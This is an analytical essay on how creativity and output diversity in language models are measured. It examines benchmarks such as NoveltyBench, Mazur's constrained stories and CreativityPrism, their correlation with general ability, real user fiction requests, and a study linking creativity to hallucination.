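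*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts how many different answers a model gives instead of averaging the distances between them. Two answers are different if someone who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot and different character names count as one. The researchers labelled 1,000 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a small model to apply it. The paper's main text reports that this model agreed with human labels on 79 per cent of 100 further pairs, but an appendix gives the figure as 71 per cent.

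The benchmark has 1,100 prompts, and each model answers each prompt ten times in separate conversations. One prompt asks for a name for a dappled-grey filly. In five published answers, GPT-4o suggested Silver Mist, Silvermist, Silvermist, Luna Cascade and Luna Mist. If the first three count as the same, the five answers contain three different names. Eight people suggested eight different names, including Oolong and Greg.

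Zhang and colleagues also calculate a utility score, so that a model cannot do well by writing varied nonsense. They imagine a user who, after each answer, has an 80 per cent chance of asking for another. Later answers therefore count for less, and repeated ones count for nothing:

utility = sum of (0.8^(i − 1) × quality of answer i, if it is new) ÷ sum of all the weights 0.8^(i − 1)

The first, fourth and fifth names for the filly are new, and their weights of 1, 0.512 and 0.410 add up to 1.92. All five weights add up to 3.36, so if every name has a quality of 8 out of 10, the utility is 8 × 1.92 ÷ 3.36, or about 4.6. Five different names of the same quality would have scored 8.

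These are the results for five of the 20 models, all of which are now old:

| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

The smallest model gave the most varied answers, but many of them were poor. Gemma 2 2B, which is also small, had the highest utility of all 20 models. A test that grades one answer per prompt would favour the larger models.

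In a further test, the larger models (Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro) received their own earlier answers and had to give a different one each time. All three then roughly matched the diversity of eight human writers. An inability to produce other answers therefore doesn't fully explain why they repeated themselves in separate conversations.

Developers can also train models to write more varied stories. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) describes rewards for groups of stories that differ in genre, style, tone and names. A model could earn part of such a reward by changing only the names, but NoveltyBench would not count those stories as different.

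### One model compared with many people

Thennal and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared the whole plots of stories written by people and by ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, for 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts. In each comparison, a program decided which of two stories had a narrative more similar to that of a reference story for the same prompt. It agreed with human annotators 82 per cent of the time.

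When one of the two candidates came from the same model as the reference, the program usually chose it, and for most of the larger models it did so 80 to 90 per cent of the time. When the reference and one candidate were both by people, the program chose the human candidate only 30.8 per cent of the time, so a person's story was usually closer to a model's story than to another person's.

Thennal and Hatzel suggest that large models write something like the average human story. If two people's stories sit at −3 and +3 on a line and a model's sits at 0, each person's story is 3 from the model's and 6 from the other person's. A model that always writes the story at 0 can therefore produce stories that each look quite human but together have none of the variety of human writing.

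This comparison is between one model and many people. A person who wrote 50 stories for the same prompt would probably repeat themselves too, and the variety of a whole forum doesn't show that each member is versatile. The forum is the right comparison for judging what happens when millions of people use the same model, but researchers would need many stories by the same person to judge whether a model is as inventive as a writer.

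### When the brief supplies the variety

Mazur gives models a different set of ten required elements for each story. These include the character and the setting, which are among the things that Hamilton and Mimno found models repeating. A model that would otherwise write about Elias in his lighthouse may have to write about a retired lock-keeper in a flooded railway station. Hundreds of such stories will look varied even if they all share a plot in which the hero finds an old letter, forgives a dead parent and watches the sun rise.

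If one measures variety as a variance, it has two parts:

total variety = average variety within a brief + variety between briefs

Suppose model A's stories have 1 unit of variety within briefs and 9 between them, while model B's have 6 and 4. Both total 10. A researcher who collects one story per brief can estimate only the total, so they would not discover that A writes almost the same story whenever it gets the same brief.

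Several results suggest that the prompt can have a large influence. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (Sedaghat Payam, 2026) compared 51,240 stories that five models wrote for 10,248 prompts, using 213 features of plot, character, point of view and similar matters. The distance between stories by different models was 41 per cent smaller when they answered the same prompt than when they answered different prompts on similar subjects.

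Sedaghat Payam warns that this figure may reflect the prompts as well as the models' own tendencies, because a prompt can determine many features of a story. Leaving out the features most closely related to each prompt hardly changed the result, but that removed only about two of the 213 features.

More detailed prompts can also make stories less alike. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) compares a plain request for the first chapter of a literary novel with requests that specify an author's background, a genre and a way of planning. The detailed requests produced more varied chapters. Within genres, the generated texts were on average more varied than human ones.

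*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 36 per cent of the variation in originality scores to the choice of prompt, 41 per cent to the choice of model and 12 per cent to the combination of the two. Only 11 per cent came from differences between repeated answers by the same model to the same prompt. These figures do not show how much the answers varied in content, because two answers can be equally original and have nothing else in common.

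A defender of constrained tests can reply that drawing variety from a prompt is a useful skill. Most people who want a story have something in mind, and a good writer makes use of it. A model that turned every brief into a lighthouse story would be worse than one that used each brief to write something different. I would add that human writers also get ideas from outside, and this isn't usually considered a fault.

 

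The reply is right, but putting a lock-keeper into a familiar plot takes much less skill than finding a plot that could only happen to a lock-keeper. A collection of stories can look equally varied either way.

### Repeating a brief and changing one element

One way to tell the two apart is to ask for many stories per brief. A benchmark could use 20 briefs with 25 stories each, instead of 500 briefs with one story each, and count the different plots for each brief. The total number of stories would stay the same, but the ranking would depend more on which 20 briefs the designer chose.

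Gwern Branwen, in *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, proposes another method, called Rubric Writing. The model receives a list of requirements, such as a cynical tone, the second person and a setting in ancient Mesoamerica. The tester then changes one requirement at a time and measures how much the text changes.

The result needs a baseline, because two stories for the same brief will differ anyway. Suppose repeated stories about the lock-keeper are 0.30 apart on average. If replacing the cracked bell with a jar of bees gives stories 0.31 apart, the bell mattered little to the story. If replacing the motivation gives 0.55, the model built its plot around the motivation. Branwen would give higher scores to more diverse sets, but a larger change isn't always better, since a writer may have good reason to keep a strong plot when only a minor object changes.

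Several of Branwen's other proposals also look at sets of texts:

- In Quilting, the model chooses some fragments from a shuffled list and writes a story based on them. A model that keeps choosing the same fragments loses marks.
- In Same But Different, the tester adds a one-line summary of each finished story to the prompt and asks for a story unlike any of them.
- In the Telephone Game, the model expands a summary into a story, summarises the story, expands the new summary and so on. The score is the number of rounds before the story stops changing.
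- In Don't Repeat Yourself, the tester adds a random word, object or number to each prompt and measures how widely the answers spread.

Don't Repeat Yourself has the same problem as random briefs, since the added item supplies some of the variety. Quilting reveals more about the model's habits because the model makes the selection.

A researcher can also examine what a brief leaves open. Mazur's ten categories do not include names, for instance, so repeated names would reveal a habit even in stories with very different elements. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) measures this repetition as the probability that two characters picked at random from a set of stories share a name. If four of ten characters are called Elara and the other six have different names, the probability is (4 × 3) ÷ (10 × 9), or about 13 per cent.

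Across 20 models and 44,782 stories, banning the usual names mostly led models to repeat other names. If all four Elaras become Lyras, the probability is still 13 per cent. A program that tracked earlier names and chose among the model's suggestions worked much better, reducing the average probability from 7.3 to 0.4 per cent. In that case, much of the variety came from the program.

Mazur also analyses each model's range of styles separately from its quality ranking. A separate measure of style is useful because a model can invent a new plot for every story and still narrate them all in the same wistful voice. But tone is one of the ten required elements, so some of the variation in tone across stories comes from the briefs. Repeating each brief would help here too, because the required tone would stay the same.

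### Separate scores for variety and task fulfilment

Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, use one score for novelty and diversity together and another for how well an answer fulfils its task. They apply the same method to practical problems, research ideas and stories. For the stories, a model receives an opening and a closing sentence and has to connect them:

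1. The model proposes ten possible next steps.
2. A program groups the proposals that mean the same thing and adds up the probabilities in each group.
3. The program calculates the semantic entropy, which is higher when the probability is spread over more groups.
4. The likeliest proposal becomes part of the story, and the process repeats until the story is complete.
5. Several model judges discuss whether the finished story is coherent and realistic and completes the plot.

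With p as the probability of each group, the formula in step 3 is

semantic entropy = −sum of (p × ln p)

Three groups with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give an entropy of 1.03. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is only 0.39, because the model nearly always continues in the same way. These are the results for stories:

| Model | Semantic entropy | Task fulfilment (0 to 1) |
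|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | 2.19 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 32B, without reasoning | 2.19 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 2.17 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.89 | 0.03 |

Across the three kinds of task, the two scores were only weakly correlated. Larger and newer models generally fulfilled their tasks better but did not have higher entropy. Tan and colleagues conclude that current training improves reasoning without widening the range of ideas that models explore.

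The way entropy was measured may also explain the story results. With ten proposals, the highest possible entropy is ln 10, or about 2.30. Three of the four models were close to that maximum, so they had little room to differ. The program puts two proposals in the same group only if each implies the other. "Elias climbed the stairs" and "Elias lit the lamp" would therefore count as different ideas, even if both led to the same ending.

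The entropy score also doesn't measure novelty against any outside reference. A model that spreads its probability over ten familiar continuations scores as well as one that spreads it over ten new ones. Tan and colleagues found that the score agreed moderately with people's judgements of which model had the broader ideas (a kappa of 0.56), but they tested this on 50 practical problems, not stories.

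## Whether the scores measure creativity or general ability

A model may score well on creativity tests simply because it is strong overall. Models with more knowledge and better training follow instructions more closely and write more fluently, which raises a story's marks even if its ideas are ordinary. The same problem arises with people, whose divergent-thinking scores correlate with general intelligence at up to 0.37, according to research that Schapiro and colleagues cite.

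To assess the construct validity of a creativity test, researchers can check whether it agrees with other measures of creativity, differs from measures of other things, and uses tasks that resemble real creative work. Nearly half of the benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered no evidence of this kind. The omission matters less for a mathematics benchmark, because solving a hard problem is itself some evidence of mathematical ability, while the value of a story's grade depends on how good the judge is.

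### Four word tests and seven benchmarks

Schapiro and colleagues applied the first two checks to 55 models from ten companies. They gave the models four word tests, the DAT, CDAT, PACE and RAT, and compared the results with published scores on seven benchmarks. LM Arena's creative-writing ranking, EQ-Bench and Mazur's benchmark rate creative writing. NoveltyBench and the Hivemind test of Jiang and colleagues measure output diversity. In Kombine, models look for analogies between unrelated things and combine parts of them into new concepts. In LiveIdeaBench, they propose a research idea from a single scientific keyword.

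The researchers measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam that covers many academic subjects. They fitted a straight line to predict each benchmark score from the exam score, subtracted the prediction from the actual score, and correlated the remainder with the word test score. The result, called the capability-adjusted correlation, depends on three ordinary correlations: v between the test and the benchmark, a between the test and the exam, and R between the benchmark and the exam.

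adjusted correlation = (v − a × R) ÷ √(1 − R²)

Suppose a word test correlates at 0.6 with a writing benchmark and at 0.6 with an exam of general ability, and the benchmark correlates at 0.8 with the exam. Adjusting the benchmark scores for exam scores lowers the test's correlation with the benchmark to (0.6 − 0.48) ÷ 0.6, or 0.2. Most of the apparent link between the test and the benchmark therefore came from general ability.

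The three correlations also limit each other. If a test follows a benchmark closely, and the benchmark follows the exam closely, the test cannot be unrelated to the exam. For any real set of scores, a must lie within √((1 − R²)(1 − v²)) of v × R. Putting the lowest possible a into the formula gives the highest possible adjusted correlation when R is positive:

highest adjusted correlation = v × √(1 − R²) + R × √(1 − v²)

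For the Arena, R is 0.87. Even a test that predicted Arena ratings perfectly would have an adjusted correlation of only 0.49, because little of the rating is independent of the exam. For Mazur's benchmark, where R is 0.47, a perfect test could reach 0.88. The limit matters less for tests that predict a benchmark only moderately well. The DAT has a raw correlation of 0.49 with the Arena, for which the formula would allow an adjusted correlation of almost 1.

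The table shows the results, with each word test's raw correlation first and its adjusted correlation second.

| Benchmark | Correlation with MMLU-Pro | DAT | CDAT | PACE | RAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM Arena, creative writing | 0.87 | 0.49 / 0.39 | 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.71 / 0.41 | 0.62 / 0.15 |
| EQ-Bench Creative Writing | 0.77 | 0.76 / 0.53 | 0.04 / 0.01 | 0.71 / 0.30 | 0.44 / 0.08 |
| Mazur's benchmark | 0.47 | 0.61 / 0.68 | 0.29 / 0.39 | 0.76 / 0.52 | 0.51 / 0.28 |
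| Hivemind (diversity) | −0.59 | 0.30 / −0.01 | 0.25 / 0.31 | −0.05 / 0.07 | −0.24 / −0.12 |
| NoveltyBench (utility) | −0.32 | 0.06 / 0.08 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.10 / 0.17 | −0.02 / −0.01 |
| Kombine | 0.61 | 0.69 / 0.32 | −0.06 / −0.26 | 0.70 / 0.22 | 0.58 / 0.14 |
| LiveIdeaBench | 0.18 | 0.23 / 0.20 | 0.05 / −0.04 | 0.44 / 0.28 | 0.23 / 0.07 |

Only five of the 28 adjusted correlations are statistically significant, and chance alone would produce one or two. The five are the DAT's correlations with all three writing benchmarks and PACE's with the Arena and Mazur's benchmark. The RAT predicts writing scores before the adjustment but has no significant correlation with them afterward, so for language models it is mostly another test of general ability.

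The DAT's lead is less secure than it looks in the table, whose figures average the scores from three kinds of word vectors. With the kind the DAT normally uses, its adjusted correlation is significant only for Mazur's benchmark, at 0.55.

None of the four tests significantly predicts output diversity, even though a high DAT score requires ten very different words. Schapiro and colleagues call this pattern "jagged creativity." A model can produce one list of very different words without producing a different list next time. The researchers also compared five base models, which had no post-training, with their post-trained versions. Post-training raised the average DAT score from 77.4 to 81.4 but reduced the number of distinct words across 40 lists from 296 to 97. For Llama 3.2 3B, the number of distinct words fell from 341 to 13 and "basket" appeared in every list after post-training, but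 its DAT score still rose by two points.

A correlation with diversity could exist but be too weak for this sample to show. Only 21 to 27 models had scores on the two diversity benchmarks, and a study of about 20 models can reliably detect only correlations of roughly 0.56 or more.

### Why 0.47 is hard to interpret

Mazur's benchmark has a much lower correlation with MMLU-Pro than the other two writing benchmarks do. This may be because it measures something closer to creativity, but the low correlation could also come from random errors or from judges giving all the strong models similar grades.

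The choice between them should take into account which models the figures cover. The researchers used an old version of Mazur's leaderboard, with grades from 0 to 10, because few of their models appeared in the later ones. Only about 17 models have both a grade there and an MMLU-Pro score, and those scores range from 62 to 87 per cent. The Arena's correlation of 0.87 comes from 40 models with MMLU-Pro scores from 22 to 89 per cent. A correlation usually shrinks when the weakest candidates are missing, just as height predicts success at basketball less well among professionals than in the whole population. Among the models that also have Mazur grades, the Arena's correlation with MMLU-Pro is only about 0.6.

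Much of the gap between 0.87 and 0.47 therefore comes from the choice of models. The rest could be chance, since with 17 models the 95 per cent interval around 0.47 runs from roughly zero to nearly 0.8.

Random error in the grades is unlikely to explain the correlation of 0.47, because each grade is an average over hundreds of stories and several judges. If error alone had lowered a true correlation of 0.87 to 0.47, only about 29 per cent of the variation in the grades would be real. The highest correlation expected between the grades and any other test would then be √0.29, or 0.54, but PACE correlates with them at 0.76.

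Nine of the 21 graded models scored between 8.0 and 8.6 for their stories, which suggests a ceiling. But the two models that lower the correlation most, OpenAI's o3-mini and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, are near the bottom. They got about 80 per cent on the exam but only 6.15 and 6.20 for their stories. Without them, the correlation would rise from 0.47 to about 0.7. Arena voters also rated the writing of both models below that of Gemma 3 27B, which scored 68 per cent on the exam and 7.99 for its stories.

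So the benchmark measures something that the exam misses, and readers notice it too. But a model that does well on exams and writes poorly is enough to explain the low correlation, so the correlation is not evidence that the difference lies in creativity. It also does not apply to Mazur's current ranking, which uses a different scoring method and mostly different models.

### Agreement between unproven tests

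The DAT's adjusted correlation of 0.68 with Mazur's grades is the highest in the table, and it is higher than the raw figure of 0.61. This can happen when a test has little to do with general ability. The adjustment then removes part of the variation in the benchmark that the test could never have predicted. (The two figures also come from slightly different sets of models.)

The DAT and Mazur's benchmark work very differently. The DAT has no judge, so the taste of model judges cannot have affected its scores. Even so, the two tests could agree either because both depend on creativity or because both depend on something else that MMLU-Pro doesn't measure.

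A wide vocabulary could improve both DAT scores and story ratings, since rare words raise DAT scores, and model judges in the five-sentence story study by Ismayilzada and colleagues preferred stories with more distinct words. Post-training could also improve both. It raised DAT scores in four of the five pairs of models, and developers who do it well probably also get better stories.

The greedy program that beats both people and models on the DAT cannot write a sentence, so it would come last on Mazur's benchmark. A high DAT score therefore does not by itself indicate an ability to write stories, although scores on the two tests correlate among language models, which share a method of training.

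Studies of people give only limited support for treating the DAT as a measure of creativity. DAT scores correlate with scores on the Alternative Uses Task at between 0.32 and 0.51. In two meta-analyses that Schapiro and colleagues cite, scores on that task correlate with people's own reports of their creative achievements at 0.17 and 0.22. If the DAT were related to achievement only through that task, the two would correlate at about 0.1 at most.

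Arena ratings, which come from readers' votes, are a better standard of comparison. Across the 21 models with both scores, Mazur's grades correlate with Arena ratings at about 0.7, and at about 0.5 after removing the part of Mazur's grades that MMLU-Pro explains. Because the two use different prompts and judges, the correlation is evidence that Mazur's benchmark measures writing that people like. But voters may like a story for its polish or ending rather than its creativity, and that would produce the same correlation.

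Adjusting for MMLU-Pro can remove too little or too much. MMLU-Pro is only one measure of general ability, so the adjusted scores may still reflect other kinds. And if knowing more helps a model invent better stories, the adjustment also removes part of its creativity. The Arena's correlation of 0.87 therefore doesn't prove that its voters ignore creativity, since more capable models may also be more creative.

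### Quality, novelty and diversity across eight tasks

*CreativityPrism* compares a wider range of creative tasks. Hou and colleagues gave 17 models three tests of divergent thinking: the DAT, listing unusual uses for an object, and answering questions such as what would happen if humans lost the ability to sleep. The models also took three writing tests: the *New Yorker* task of Chakrabarty and colleagues, five-sentence stories with three required words, and continuations of human texts, which were scored with the Creativity Index. Finally, the models had to write programs without using certain techniques and find a new solution to a mathematics problem.

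The researchers sorted 17 measures from these tasks into quality, novelty and diversity, rescaled each to run from 0 to 1, and averaged them. They kept novelty and diversity apart because a model can give many different but ordinary answers, or the same unusual answer every time.

The largest models scored about 15 per cent higher than the smaller open ones in writing and in programming and mathematics, but had no significant advantage in divergent thinking. In an earlier version of the study, Mistral-7B, a small model, scored 0.76 for divergent thinking and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.60, although DeepSeek-R1 did twice as well on programming and mathematics.

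Measures of quality generally correlated positively with each other across tasks, and so did measures of diversity. Measures of novelty often had weak or negative correlations with the other measures and with each other. In the earlier version, the surprise score for short stories had a correlation of −0.25 with the share of new techniques in programs. With 17 models, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance, but two measures of the same ability should have a much higher correlation.

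Hou and colleagues conclude that a model's creativity in one area is a poor predictor of its creativity in another. The low correlations between their measures are weak evidence for this because the measures are flawed. The surprise formula, for example, can give a score of zero to a story that changes subject abruptly. The conclusion may still be true, since people who write original novels are not usually original programmers.

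In the earlier version, all the measures from the *New Yorker* task correlated with each other at more than 0.85, but the scoring method could explain part of this. If one model judge answers every question about a story, its answers can all reflect one overall judgment of the story, so 14 questions may provide little more information than one. The diversity category has a different problem because it includes the DAT, which measures variety within one list. Schapiro and colleagues found no link between DAT scores and variety across repeated answers.

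*CreativityPrism* includes neither CS4 nor Mazur's benchmark, so it does not show how tests with many content constraints relate to other measures of creativity.

### Models that obey and models that invent

Besides general knowledge, a high score could reflect skill at following instructions. A constrained test requires that skill, and Schapiro and colleagues did not adjust for it. Suppose there are four models, one for each combination of good or poor instruction-following and high or low inventiveness. The two that follow instructions well meet 95 per cent of the constraints, and the other two meet 60 per cent. A perfect judge of inventiveness alone gives the inventive models 0.90 and the others 0.60. The constrained score multiplies the two numbers, much as CS4 multiplies coherence by constraint satisfaction.

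| Model | Obeys | Invents | Constrained score | Score for an open request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | well | well | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| B | well | badly | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| C | badly | well | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| D | badly | badly | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The constrained test correctly puts A first and D last, but it hardly distinguishes B from C, which have opposite strengths. Changing the weights does not solve the problem. If ten of 16 equally weighted grades concern the required elements, as in Mazur's old rubric, and the other six concern invention, the dull model, B, scores 0.82 for creativity and the inventive one, C, scores only 0.71.

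An open request easily separates B from C, but A and C both score 0.90 on it. That score may come from repeating a memorized story, which constraints are meant to prevent.

The simplest remedy is to publish separate scores for constraint satisfaction and story quality, so that readers can see whether a model is good at following constraints, writing stories, or both. This is harder with paired comparisons, because the judge's single verdict combines the two. Researchers could also test how well models follow instructions when invention matters little, by asking each one to include the same ten elements in an office memo. They could then check whether story scores still differ between models that do equally well on the memo.

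Models that follow instructions well are probably also more inventive, since better training improves both skills. If so, most models would be like A or D, and a constrained test would rank them fairly well. Confusing the two skills matters most when developers train a model heavily on only one of them.

It also matters less among the strongest models. If every model in a ranking meets nearly all the constraints, as GPT-5 Mini did in the tests by Sharma and colleagues, they are all like A or B, and only the quality of their stories distinguishes them. The ranking then depends on the judges, who may not reward invention either.

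A defender of constrained writing can also object that the table separates two skills that overlap. A writer can mention a cracked bell simply by following instructions, but making the plot depend on it takes invention. The objection is fair for stories that integrate their elements well, and it is a reason to have judges rate how well each element is integrated separately from whether it appears.

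One result from the CDAT, a word test, suggests that staying on topic can matter more to readers than novelty. The test's novelty score did not correlate significantly with Arena ratings (−0.12), but closeness to the cue did, both before adjustment (0.50) and after (0.33).

### What people ask for when they want a story

Whether the tasks resemble real creative writing depends partly on what people ask models to write. The best public evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to make public in exchange for free access. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) examined 573,453 English conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 and found requests for fiction in 34 per cent of them. About half of these requests were for fan fiction, which uses characters and settings from existing works, and about a quarter were sexually explicit.

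Many users' requests contained long lists of content constraints, as benchmark prompts do. One user wanted a story about Meredith Lexington, a news editor who travels back to 1994 to prevent her parents' forced marriage. The 182-word prompt specified a scarf from the market, a runaway car, the name of a school and the identity of a murderer. GPT-3.5 worked nearly all of the requirements into a 679-word story.

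Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026), in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, collected 275,635 story prompts from a larger version of the same data. The median prompt had 114 words, and the median response had 450, about the length of a story in Mazur's benchmark. The 114-word median is somewhat too high for story requests in general, because the researchers discarded every prompt of fewer than 20 words, which excludes typical requests such as "a story about a dragon".

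Still, Meredith's scarf and school belong to a plot that the user already imagined. Mazur's elements come from a random draw, so the model must find a reason for them to appear together. This may make the benchmark a better test of invention, but it also makes the task less like most requests.

Mazur's benchmark scores one answer to one brief, but users also revise. Deshmukh and colleagues reconstructed 24,291 groups of related prompts, in which people kept a core story and added, removed or changed parts of it. People most often changed the plot. In 94.2 per cent of the revisions, the closest earlier prompt was in a different conversation, so a study of single conversations would miss most of them. Mysore, Das and colleagues (2025) likewise found that people who write with AI assistants refine and steer the text over several turns instead of accepting the first answer.

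In 600 groups with at least three successive revisions, the final story used only slightly more unusual vocabulary than the first. Deshmukh and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers use realistic edits to create variants of their prompts. They had a model propose edits based on the kinds they had observed. The resulting changes to both prompts and stories were closer in size to those from real edits than the changes produced by two other methods. This would be a practical way to carry out Branwen's proposal of changing one requirement at a time.

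The benchmarks and the requests differ most on novelty. Someone who asks for a romance between two characters from a video game wants the model to draw on existing material, and Gupta and colleagues point out that predictability is not always a fault in such genres. Among users with at least two fiction conversations, near-duplicate prompts made up an average of 42 per cent of fiction requests. The most active user began nearly the same story thousands of times. An entirely new plot might score well for creativity without giving this user what they asked for.

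WildChat is not a fair sample of readers, let alone of writers. Its free chatbots were on a website for AI developers and required no account, which may have attracted people who wanted explicit material. Two per cent of users produced more than 80 per cent of the fiction conversations. When Gupta and colleagues counted only one conversation per user, the share of fiction fell from 34 to 7.1 per cent. The models were also old, and people may now ask for more ambitious stories.

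A creativity test does not have to resemble popular requests. Proving a new theorem is a good test of mathematical creativity, even though most people never ask a mathematician for one. But a model's rank in writing stories from random elements may be a poor guide to how well it will continue someone's fan fiction or help a novelist with a third draft.

### A claim about hallucination that depends on story tests

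Researchers have begun to use creativity benchmarks to study other questions, and any uncertainty about the scores carries over into their conclusions. Glazer and colleagues, for example, argue that creativity and hallucination, the tendency to state invented facts, depend on some of the same internal components of a model. If so, training models to make fewer factual errors may also make them less creative.

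In their first experiment, which used CS4 and the five-sentence stories to search for important components, they averaged each component's rank on the two tests and took the top ten for each model. As a control, they also removed 200 randomly chosen components, one at a time. Some of the top ten, when removed, improved factual accuracy clearly more than the random components did.

The second experiment used only the five-sentence stories. The researchers recorded each model's internal activity while it wrote stories from a prompt that ruled out the obvious plot, and again while it wrote straightforward stories with the same three words. The difference between the average activity in the two cases gave them a "creativity direction", which they added to or subtracted from the model's activity while it answered questions. In one model, going from the strongest subtraction to the strongest addition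 lowered accuracy on trivia from 50.0 to 33.8 per cent and raised the surprise score of its stories from 0.058 to 0.083.

Comparing the models' activity during wrong and right answers gave a second direction. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.74 in one model and 0.69 in the other. An unrelated direction, for positive or negative sentiment, had a similarity below zero with both directions.

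Because these are interventions inside the models, they are stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than a correlation between two benchmarks. It is less clear that the mechanism is creativity. The prompt for the creative stories told the models to avoid the expected plot, so the direction may represent a general push away from likely answers. Such a push would make a story less predictable without necessarily making it better. It would also make trivia answers less accurate, because the most likely answer to a trivia question is often the right one.

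CS4 also depends on following instructions, so some of the components may matter for that rather than for inventing. However, the trivia prompt also included an instruction to answer in a single word or phrase, and the models' answers stayed about the same length after the removals. This suggests that worse instruction-following isn't the whole explanation.

Glazer and colleagues also tried the creativity direction on two other tests, unusual uses of objects and the DAT. Subtracting it lowered scores on both tests in both models, and adding it raised scores in three of the four cases. This makes it less likely that the effect depends on a quirk of the story tests. However, a push towards unlikely words should also raise DAT scores, so these results don't rule out that explanation.

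Two more comparisons would make the study decisive. The researchers could rank the same components by their effect on a plain test of instruction following, to see whether the same ones came first. They could also have people read stories written with and without those components and rate originality and quality separately. If neither rating was lower without the components, developers could remove them to improve accuracy without losing creativity.
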